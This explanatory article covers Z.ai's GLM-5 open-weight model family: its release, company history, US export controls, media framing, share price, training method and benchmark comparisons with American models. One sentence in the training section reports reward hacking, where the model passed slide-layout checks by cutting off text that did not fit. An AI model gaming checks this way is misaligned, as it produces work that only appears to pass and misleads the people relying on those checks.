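# GLM-5 and the geopolitics of Chinese open-weight AI models

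## What is GLM-5, and who released it?

GLM-5 is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to read and write ordinary language and computer code. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in February 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. Z.ai put all of these parameters, also called weights, online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions.

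Z.ai designed GLM-5 for "complex systems engineering and long-horizon agentic tasks," according to its model card, *GLM-5* (2026). These are long programming jobs in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model drew wider interest because Z.ai claimed at its release that it was close to the best American models in coding and that it ran on Chinese chips. Washington was then tightening its limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

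Accounts of the release date differ by a day. Reuters, reporting from Beijing, put it on Wednesday 11 February. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) and Z.ai's own release log, *New Released* (2026), put the official release on Thursday 12 February. The weights were public on the 11th. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced the creation of the download page to that day, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5*, also described the 1.51-terabyte download and tried the model.

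Z.ai posted the files on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. People who did not want to run the model themselves could use a free web chat or pay Z.ai for access through its programming interface (API). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists the API price as $1.00 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $3.20 per million tokens of output. Willison reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

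### Size and design

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks and a small routing component that picks a few of them to process each token. For any one token, it uses 40 billion "active" parameters out of a total of 744 billion, a little over 5 per cent. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

The design lets a developer make a model larger without proportionally increasing the computation needed for each token. Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters in total but only a quarter more active ones.

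In normal use, all of the model's sub-networks have to stay loaded in memory, because each token may need different ones. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which matches the download Willison described. Z.ai also offers a compressed version at one byte per parameter. Z.ai's sample commands for running the model split the work across eight processors, so although the weights are free, running them at a useful speed takes a server that few individuals own.

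### The company

Z.ai came out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded the company in 2019, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. The academic link has lasted, as both founders are listed as authors on the GLM-5 technical report. GLM stands for General Language Model, the name of a training method that researchers from the group published in 2022, in which a model is trained to fill in randomly deleted stretches of text.

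Z.ai's first funding came from China's large internet companies. In 2023 it raised 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million) from investors that included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group, Xiaomi and the venture capital firm HongShan. A Saudi investor, Prosperity7 Ventures, joined a $400 million round in May 2024 that valued the company at about $3 billion. Z.ai has also sold to public bodies, and in May 2025 it won a government contract worth 61 million yuan for city projects in Hangzhou.

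On 8 January 2026 Z.ai became the first of China's major language-model developers to float on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, raising more than half a billion US dollars. Its rival MiniMax followed within the month. By August 2026 the stock market valued Z.ai at about $62 billion, about twenty times its May 2024 valuation. Z.ai released GLM-5 about five weeks after the flotation. Its share price moved with its model launches, and rose 11.5 per cent on the day it published the weights of the next version. This is a reason to treat its announcements with some caution, though the same is true of other companies. Reuters noted that Z.ai still earned most of its revenue inside China when it released GLM-5.

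The company's name changes can make older coverage hard to follow. In China it is called Zhipu, short for Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. Abroad it used the name Zhipu AI until July 2025, when it adopted the brand Z.ai. Later that year it changed its official name to Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it appeared on the Hong Kong exchange under that name in January 2026. In July 2026 it changed its English name again, to Z.AI Co., Ltd. Reuters and Caixin Global still called it "Zhipu AI" when GLM-5 came out.

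### Open weights, training and inference

GLM-5 is more accurately described as "open-weight" than "open-source", the term Z.ai uses and most of the press adopted. With ordinary software, anyone who has the source code that programmers wrote can rebuild the program. The equivalent for a language model would be the training data, together with the code and settings that turned the data into parameters. Z.ai released the parameters but not the training data.

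DeepLearning.AI lists GLM-5's training data, training method and "specific architecture" as undisclosed. That seems a little harsh about the architecture, since the model runs in openly available software and anyone can inspect how its layers fit together. Z.ai also published a technical report and "slime", the software it built for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. But nobody outside the company could rebuild GLM-5 from what it has published.

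With the weights alone, a company can run GLM-5 on its own machines without sending queries to Z.ai, and Z.ai has no technical means of withdrawing a copy once someone has downloaded it. Developers can also train the model further on their own material and distribute the resulting derivative model. They cannot learn from the files which texts or chips were used to make GLM-5, and several of the disputes about the model depend on questions of that sort.

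Any such model needs computing for training, which produces its parameters, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. GLM-5's training began with 28.5 trillion tokens of text, compared with 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, and continued with further rounds that included reinforcement learning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the first stage alone would have needed roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter, or some 80 billion for each token.

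Training also demands more of the hardware than inference does. To train a model of this size, a developer has to link thousands of chips and keep them exchanging data for weeks. Inference can be split into many separate jobs that each need only a small group of chips, so weaker chips can handle it more easily. Reuters reported that the Chinese processors Z.ai named in its announcement, including Huawei's Ascend line and chips from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, were for inference. Whether Chinese chips were also used to train GLM-5 is disputed.

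Inference costs can still strain a company with a popular model, because they grow with every user. Later in February, Z.ai ran short of computing power and restricted new sign-ups. Customers complained, and the company's shares fell 23 per cent.

### Export controls and the Entity List

Some American export controls require a licence to supply advanced chips and related technology to certain countries or companies. The most powerful AI chips need a licence for China, whoever the buyer is. Other controls apply to organisations named on the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department has published since 1997. The department first used the list to identify organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and later for a much wider range of national security and foreign policy reasons. It added Huawei in May 2019. By July 2024 the list contained about 715 Chinese organisations,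 and in January 2025 the department added Z.ai, citing national security.

The listing requires sellers to get a licence before supplying Z.ai with goods, software or technology covered by the export rules. This applies both to American firms and to foreign firms passing on American items.

Under Commerce Department guidance, Americans may buy from a company on the list, so Z.ai's listing does not by itself stop an American business from downloading GLM-5, paying for Z.ai's API or building a product on either. Other laws, or the rules of a particular agency or employer, may still forbid these uses. The listing does cover supplying Z.ai, which a customer could be doing by sending controlled technical data to its servers.

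In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. This could affect Z.ai, which has offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East, but the department suspended the rule that November and has since prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The other rule covers remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre without owning or importing the chips. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese AI firms with more than a set amount of computing power, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, and looks less exposed to this rule than its Beijing rival Moonshot,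 which rents capacity abroad for training.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that grew out of a hedge fund, had raised many of the same questions a year before GLM-5. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, also under the MIT licence. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and a long argument began over whether export controls were working. "DeepSeek moment" has since become a stock phrase for a Chinese release that startles the American industry, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, applied it to one of GLM-5's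 successors. GLM-5 itself uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a published technique in which the model consults only a selection of the earlier text for each new token, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs.

### The GLM-5 family

Z.ai has replaced its flagship model four times since February, but did not make it any bigger in the first six months. In its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai lists all three models at 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with improved later-stage training. Z.ai has also released smaller side models, such as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August. The flagship models are listed below.

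- GLM-5, 11 February 2026 (12 February in Z.ai's log): weights under the MIT licence.
- GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026: open weights, after a release to subscribers in late March; Z.ai built it to work for up to eight hours on a single task.
- GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026: open weights; it can take in one million tokens at once, up from 200,000.
- GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 (18 August in Z.ai's log): Z.ai held the weights back until 28 August because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, and then released them under a licence of their own, shown on the model page *GLM-5.3*, instead of the MIT licence.
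- GLM-5.4, 23 November 2026: open to all subscribers of Z.ai's coding plan, as Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported; Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's plan to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening".
- GLM-5.5, planned for November 2026 and late: a model of about 3 trillion parameters, which one of Reuters' sources expects could slip to early 2027 or beyond, as Constantin reports.

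## How was the release presented in China and abroad?

In February 2026, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5 was the strongest open-weight model, that it came close to the best American models, and that it used Chinese chips. News agencies mostly attributed these claims to the company, while Chinese state media presented them as a national success. By the summer, some Western commentators were claiming more for GLM-5.2 than Z.ai had claimed for GLM-5.

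### What Z.ai claimed

Z.ai's comparisons of GLM-5 with American models varied between documents. In its English press release, *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI*, Z.ai wrote that GLM-5 "approaches" Claude Opus 4.5, which the American company Anthropic had released in November 2025, in practical programming. In the technical report, *GLM-5*, published later that month, Z.ai's researchers used the stronger word "comparable" for the average of eight benchmarks and added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to the comparison. They also conceded that "a significant gap" to Opus 4.5 remained on long chains of programming tasks. By then Anthropic also had a newer model, Opus 4.6, which clearly outperformed GLM-5 in one of the report's comparisons.

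Z.ai's claim to lead the open-weight models was narrower and better supported. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, both ranked GLM-5 first among open models. On Artificial Analysis, it overtook a Moonshot model that was only a few weeks old, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026), so the lead changed often.

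Z.ai's English press release did not mention chips. On the Chinese social network Weibo, however, the company named seven Chinese chip platforms that it had adapted GLM-5 to run on, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026), a news flash whose headline mistranslates the company's name. Z.ai lists the same seven in its technical report, where it calls GLM-5 "full-stack adapted" to Chinese processors "from the first day". The report's chapter on this adaptation covers only inference, although a reader could easily take the wording to include training. The chapter mainly describes how Z.ai's engineers compressed the model to fit on a single Huawei machine and made it run faster there.

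Z.ai also presented the release as a way of overcoming prejudice against Chinese models. Before the launch, it had put GLM-5 on OpenRouter anonymously, under the name "Pony Alpha", and the model rose to the top of the service's popularity ranking. Z.ai's researchers wrote that revealing who had made the model had the effect of "silencing doubts about whether Chinese LLMs could compete at the frontier level".

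Z.ai's own preliminary figures fit that story poorly. They show that 25 per cent of users guessed that Pony Alpha was a new Claude model, 20 per cent guessed DeepSeek, 10 per cent guessed Grok (from Elon Musk's AI company), and the rest guessed GLM-5. That would mean about 45 per cent guessed correctly and about 65 per cent guessed a Chinese model. Most of these users apparently found it believable that a Chinese company had built it.

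### News agencies, state media and developers

Reuters was careful to attribute the comparison with Claude, citing "Chinese media reports" in an early version of its launch story, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* (2026), and Z.ai's press release in a later version.

CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, told the Pony Alpha story far more dramatically on 17 February. It described developers watching "in astonishment" as the model built a working compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) without human help. It said Silicon Valley had "speculated wildly" about GPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and that the model it had been chasing "was, in fact, Chinese". CGTN's list of guesses omits GLM-5, which was the most common guess by Z.ai's count.

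The Beijing Municipal Government focused more on the company and the city. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), published on 2 March, it wrote that Z.ai's stock market listing "firmly establishes Beijing at the forefront" of the global race in large models. It credited Chinese developers with a growing presence in open source, competitive performance and low cost.

On 30 July, the Beijing Municipal Government made fairly restrained claims about GLM-5.2's rank. It placed the model "among the top global open-source models" and called its coding "internationally leading", but did not compare it with any American model by name. It quoted unnamed industry insiders who praised Z.ai for avoiding "brute-force scaling", meaning heavy spending on computing power, and for relying on local talent and engineering. It also presented the open licence as a Chinese contribution to developers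 everywhere, available "without geographic restrictions". It did not mention Chinese chips, and referred only in general terms to optimising hardware and software together.

Two Western developers who wrote about GLM-5 in its first days had more practical interests. Simon Willison's launch-day post, *GLM-5*, covered the model's size, its licence and its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. He thought the pelican was good but the bicycle was disappointing. Maxime Labonne, an AI engineer, wrote of an "inflection point" for Chinese AI in his post, also titled *GLM-5*, but warned that 99 per cent of users would only ever reach the model through a paid service.

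### The rush before the Lunar New Year

The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, six days after Z.ai published the weights. Several of its rivals were aiming to release models the same week. MiniMax released M2.5 on the same evening as GLM-5. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had just released the video generator Seedance 2.0, and Alibaba had just released a new image model.

Bloomberg called the holiday a crucial window for winning users. Macau Post Daily's *Chinese AI firms race to release models, angling for next DeepSeek moment* reported that the largest companies were using it to tie people to their chat assistants. That reason fits Z.ai less well, since it built GLM-5 mainly for programmers. It seems more likely that Z.ai wanted to release its model before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek had caused its global upset just before the previous year's holiday, and the industry expected its next model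 during this one. The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026) reported that companies were hurrying products out to pre-empt it, and quoted the fund manager Xiadong Bao as saying that the performance gap with American models was "shrinking rapidly".

The Chinese government also had an interest in the timing, as it was encouraging Chinese firms to train and run their models on less advanced domestic chips. Reuters noted that the government was keen to use frontier models to show progress towards self-sufficiency. GLM-5 suited that purpose well because it ranked first among open models and came with a list of Chinese processors.

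### The share price

Z.ai's shares rose as much as 42 per cent on 12 February, the day of the official launch, and closed up 29 per cent at HK$402 (Lv, 2026, *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*). Labonne's figure of 34 per cent for release day may have been taken during trading. On 13 February the shares touched HK$492, which Bloomberg put at around 120 per cent above the previous week's close. On 20 February they rose another 43 per cent to HK$725, according to Deep News' *AI Powerhouse Unveils Groundbreaking Model with Four Major Innovations*.

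Some of the rise came before the launch. The figures from Lv and Bloomberg imply that the share price rose almost 40 per cent, from roughly HK$224 at the end of the previous week to HK$312 at the close on 11 February. Z.ai released the model late that evening, after the market had closed. Investors may have guessed who was behind Pony Alpha, or may have been buying shares in Chinese AI companies in general. MiniMax also gained about 40 per cent over the week, while the Hang Seng Tech Index of larger technology firms hardly moved.

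Investors also had other news from Z.ai to react to. *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reports that on 12 February the company raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 per cent for new customers, citing a rapid increase in users. Z.ai had also hired advisers for a second listing, in Shanghai.

JPMorgan named Z.ai and MiniMax as its top picks in the sector, but within the week Z.ai's shares had passed the bank's year-end target of HK$400. Bloomberg suggested that thin trading was exaggerating the price swings. Z.ai also made a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global. Because so many things affected the share price, it is weak evidence of the model's quality.

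### GLM-5.2 and the "DeepSeek moment"

The comparison with DeepSeek became common in June, with GLM-5.2. Z.ai gave subscribers access to the model on 13 June, one day after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its most advanced public model, to comply with a US government order to block foreign users.

In its launch statement, *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, Z.ai called the sudden restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable" and promised "radical openness" in the face of "external blockades and restrictions". The company had talked about engineering in its February press release, but now it presented itself as the supplier that would not cut anyone off. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48 per cent the following Monday, to HK$1,620, before falling back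 to HK$1,404 at noon. The noon price was about three and a half times the closing price on GLM-5's launch day.

Much of the praise came from Americans with experience of the best closed models. Shen reported that Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, called GLM-5.2 the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver". The Reuters journalists Chen and Soni reported on 2 July that some experts called it a "mini DeepSeek moment". The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told them the label was right only "in a narrower, developer-centric sense", because he expected companies to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and keep using OpenAI and Anthropic for the rest. Chen and Soni reported no sell-off in technology shares like the one that followed DeepSeek's R1.

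Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models closely, accepted the comparison with R1 in the Interconnects article *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. He thought GLM-5.2 did for coding agents, the product behind Anthropic's fast-growing revenue, what R1 had done for reasoning models. It was the first open model that felt right to him as a coding agent.

But Lambert still thought the United States was ahead. He counted 204 days from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 to that of GLM-5.2, the first open model he judged to have reached the same threshold. Z.ai had said in February, 79 days after Opus 4.5 was released, that GLM-5 was approaching it. If "comparable" is taken literally, the lag was less than half Lambert's estimate. He based his judgement on his own use and the reactions of people he trusted. He also said he had not tried GLM-5.1, so an open model may have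 reached the threshold somewhat earlier than he thought.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more sceptical in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model, and probably closer to the frontier than R1 had been, but still put it "substantially behind the absolute frontier". He wrote that one could argue for a lag of four to seven months by counting from public release dates, looking only at tasks that GLM-5.2 could do, and ignoring both Anthropic's strongest class of models and his own belief that Z.ai had trained on Claude's outputs. He treated its benchmark scores as an upper limit on its ability, since its results got worse on tests that were harder to prepare for. *The Economist*, as quoted by The Philippine Star (2026), similarly complained that Chinese models in general did well where answers were clearly right or wrong, but worse on open-ended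 problems that needed sustained judgement.

In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, doubted that the gap could be measured from released models, since Chinese laboratories might well have better ones in private. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, said in the same article that China still lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model.

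### What David Sacks said

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", was still advising the president on technology in June. Early that month he put the American lead at six to nine months. In late June he said GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". On the *All-In* podcast he called it "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and "right up there with GPT 5.5".

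The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described Sacks's remark as conceding "rough parity", the outlet's own phrase, and contrasted it with his earlier estimate. The two statements are easier to reconcile than the article suggests. When Sacks spoke, Washington had not yet lifted its curbs on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, so "currently available" excluded the strongest American systems. A Chinese model could match what was on sale that week and still be months behind what American laboratories had built.

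Sacks was also arguing for a policy, saying on the podcast that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". He made the same case in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat American models in blind tests of web programming. He wrote that bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks's argument is stronger the closer Chinese models are to American ones, so there is reason to check his comparisons against test results.

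The Next Web also reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on about 100,000 Huawei processors, with no American hardware at any stage. That goes well beyond the inference work Z.ai described for GLM-5 in February.

Most of what people said about these models, in Beijing and in Washington, depends on two factual claims that need testing:

- **Closeness to the frontier:** how far GLM-5 and its successors were behind the best American models of the same date, on tests that Z.ai did not run itself.
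- **Independence from American chips:** whether Z.ai used Chinese processors only to run the finished models, or to train them as well.

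## How close did GLM-5 come to the best American models?

In February 2026, GLM-5 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 on many standard tests but behind it on long programming jobs. It was further behind Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released six days before GLM-5. Z.ai's later versions were much better, but American companies kept releasing new models too. In early December, the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, not Z.ai, and was about three months behind the American leader on one widely used scale. Estimates from other methods ranged from two to ten months, and that range reflects how the gap was measured as much as the models themselves.

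### How Z.ai built the model

Z.ai first trained a base model to continue text, then trained it to answer questions and work as an agent. Its technical report, *GLM-5*, describes both stages.

The base model has 80 layers, which each token passes through in order, and 256 "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. Z.ai used fewer layers than in its previous generation because chips that hold different experts have to exchange data at every layer, which takes time.

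Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, about 27 trillion of them in short passages, with priority given to code and reasoning texts early on. It then moved to longer documents in three steps: 1 trillion tokens in passages of up to 32,000 tokens, 500 billion in passages of up to 128,000, and 50 billion in passages of up to 200,000. This part of the training included about 10 million pairs of software problem reports and the code changes that fixed them, similar to the work Z.ai wanted the model to do.

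A language model ordinarily compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces this work by using a small component, the indexer, to score the earlier tokens for relevance. The model then computes full attention over only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. Z.ai's researchers say this cuts attention computation on long inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That is less than one might expect from ignoring about 99 per cent of a 200,000-token text, probably because the indexer still has to process all of it.

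Z.ai added sparse attention to the finished base model. It warmed up the new component for 1,000 steps, then trained the whole model on 20 billion more tokens, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used for the same switch. The researchers call the method "lossless by construction", which is a little stronger than their measurements support. On two tests of questions about long texts, the sparse version scored higher on one (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on the other (63.0 against 66.3).

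Z.ai next trained the model to imitate examples of good answers and agent work, then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agent tasks, and general conversation. Finally, it used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that later rounds had weakened.

The agent round is the most distinctive part. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in a real program, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. Z.ai built more than 10,000 of these tasks from thousands of software projects in nine programming languages. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the group:

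advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose three of eight attempts pass the tests (reward 1) and five fail (reward 0). The average is 0.375, so each success counts for +0.625 and each failure for −0.375. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Some attempts take far longer than others. If the model can't learn from any of them until the slowest finishes, most of the chips stand idle. Z.ai therefore split the work between two groups of chips, an arrangement it describes as "asynchronous." One group runs the model on tasks continuously. The other updates the parameters whenever enough attempts have come in, and periodically sends the new version back to the first group.

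The drawback is that the parameters may change several times during one long attempt, so the training procedure ends up learning from choices that an older version of the model made. To limit the damage, Z.ai compares two probabilities for each token:

ratio = probability under the current version ÷ probability when the model produced the token

If the ratio falls outside a set range around 1, the procedure ignores that token. It also discards attempts that began too many versions ago and those that failed only because the test environment crashed.

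When Z.ai used automatic rewards to train GLM-5 to make presentation slides, the model satisfied the layout checks by cutting off text that did not fit, and the engineers had to rewrite the checks.

### How much computing the training took

By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the computing for the base model comes to:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

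Nvidia's H100, a common American training chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision usual for training. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. At 40 per cent of it, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training the base model would take about 4.8 million H100-hours, or 20 days on 10,000 chips. The H100 is only a unit of measurement here, and Z.ai may have used other chips.

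This estimate covers only pre-training, including the later steps with long documents. It omits experiments, failed runs, the extra attention computation on long texts, and reinforcement learning, which could itself be substantial for a model that learned from so many long agent tasks. The 40 per cent is an assumption, and at 30 per cent the total would be 6.4 million hours.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, exactly what the same rule gives for that model. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴, so GLM-5's training run seems to have been fairly ordinary for a large Chinese open-weight model. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out six months before GLM-5, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, almost ten times the figure for GLM-5. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the true ratio could be quite different.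 If the estimate is about right, Z.ai came close to matching the American models with far less computing than they used.

### Z.ai's own results in February

Z.ai's researchers compared GLM-5 with three American models on about two dozen tests. The table shows some of the results. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, and higher is better throughout.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
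|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source programs | 77.8 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in several programming languages | 73.3 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 72.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs on a command line | 56.2 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer very hard expert questions | 30.5 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 35.4 |
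| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 86.0 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| BrowseComp, with context management | Find obscure facts on the web | 75.9 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending-machine business for a year | $4,432 | $4,967 | $5,478 | $3,591 |

Z.ai's claim that GLM-5 approaches Opus 4.5 in programming looks fair on these figures. GLM-5 was three to four points behind Opus 4.5 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on each of the first three tests. The gaps were larger on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, where Gemini and GPT-5.2 led GLM-5 by about six points. In the vending-machine simulation, GLM-5 finished with about four-fifths as much money as Gemini.

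The stronger claim, that GLM-5 was "comparable" to Opus 4.5 on the average of eight tests, depends heavily on BrowseComp. On the seven tests with percentage scores, GLM-5 averages about 1.5 points more than Opus 4.5, using the no-tools scores for Humanity's Last Exam. Without BrowseComp, it averages about 1.3 points less on the remaining six. BrowseComp scores are also very sensitive to the software around the model. GLM-5's score rose from 55.3 to 75.9 per cent as Z.ai's engineers changed how the agent discards old search results.

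Some of the other comparisons slightly favour GLM-5. With tools, it scored 50.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of all three American models, but Z.ai tested it only on the text questions and compared that score with the American models' scores on the full exam. On Terminal-Bench, Z.ai mentions "even better results" after correcting ambiguous instructions, but it lists a score on the corrected version only for GLM-5. It also wrote a prompt tailored to GLM-5 for SWE-bench. None of this is unusual when a company tests its own model, and it probably affects the scores by a few points rather than tens of points.

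The technical report is more revealing on CC-Bench-V2, Z.ai's private set of programming jobs, because there the company published results that did not flatter it. In one part, a model builds a complete web page or application from a list of requirements. An AI agent then clicks through the result and checks each item. (The agent runs on Claude. In a sample of 130 items, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 94 per cent of the time.)

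On projects in HTML, the basic language of web pages, GLM-5 met 76.3 per cent of individual requirements and Opus 4.5 met 82.2 per cent. The gap was wider for projects done entirely right, at 38.9 per cent for GLM-5 and 52.2 per cent for Opus. On projects in Vue, a popular web framework, GLM-5 met slightly more of the individual requirements than Opus but got only 32.7 per cent of projects entirely right, compared with 46.9 per cent for Opus.

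GLM-5 was weakest, relative to Opus 4.5, at the long jobs for which Z.ai had advertised it. In CC-Bench's chained tasks, a model makes a series of changes to the same program, each building on the last. Opus succeeded on 61.6 per cent of these tasks and GLM-5 on 52.3 per cent. On single changes to server software, the two models were almost level, at 26.9 and 25.8 per cent. Z.ai's researchers explain that a poor edit early in the chain can break later ones without anyone noticing. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right about 74 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step that would fall to about 60 per cent.

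### What outside tests showed

The best independent test in the technical report is SWE-rebench, whose maintainers keep collecting new software problems so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. In the January 2026 round, GLM-5 solved 42.1 per cent of the problems and Opus 4.5 solved 43.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 solved 52.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 solved 51.7 per cent.

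This supports Z.ai's comparison with Opus 4.5, but that comparison quickly became dated, since Opus 4.6 was almost 11 points ahead. SWE-rebench also shows less improvement over GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, than the older SWE-bench Verified does. GLM-4.7 solved 41.3 per cent of the SWE-rebench problems, less than a point below GLM-5, whereas the gap on SWE-bench Verified was four points. With five tries per problem, GLM-4.7 solved more than GLM-5 (56.3 per cent against 50.0). One round of one test is limited evidence, but the pattern would be consistent with some of GLM-5's gains being specific to well-known benchmarks.

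Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, scored GLM-5 at 50 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to reach 50, and it scored 8 points higher than GLM-4.7.

GLM-5 does less well on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. It scores 146.6, compared with 149.9 for Opus 4.5 and 155.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, which taken at face value puts GLM-5 about ten months behind. But the uncertainty range for GLM-5 runs from 143.9 to 153.0, which includes Opus 4.5's score, so Epoch's data do not refute Z.ai's claim. They also leave some doubt about GLM-5's lead among open models, since Kimi K2.5, released two weeks earlier, scores 148.2.

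A separate dispute is over whether GLM-5 owed part of its ability to distillation (training on the outputs of American models). That dispute is more about how Z.ai reached these scores than about what the model could do.

### From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4

The next version, GLM-5.1, lived up to the February claim, at least on Epoch's scale. It scores 149.9, level with Opus 4.5, and its weights came out in April, 134 days after Opus 4.5.

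Artificial Analysis has the most complete series of scores for later versions, but it revised its index twice between February and August. Scores in different columns below are therefore on different scales and cannot be compared. For example, the one-point difference between GLM-5 (50) and GLM-5.2 (51) does not mean that Z.ai made almost no progress in four months.

| Model | Index v4.0 | Index v4.1 | Index v4.1.1 |
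|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (February) | 50 | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 (April) | – | 40 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | – | 51 | 53 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | – | – | 60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | – | – | 57 |

GLM-5.2 brought the largest single improvement, scoring 11 points above GLM-5.1 at the same size. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), it was 7 points ahead of the next open models, from MiniMax and DeepSeek. It did especially well on a set of realistic office tasks, where it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement came from writing more tokens, about 43,000 for each task in the index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

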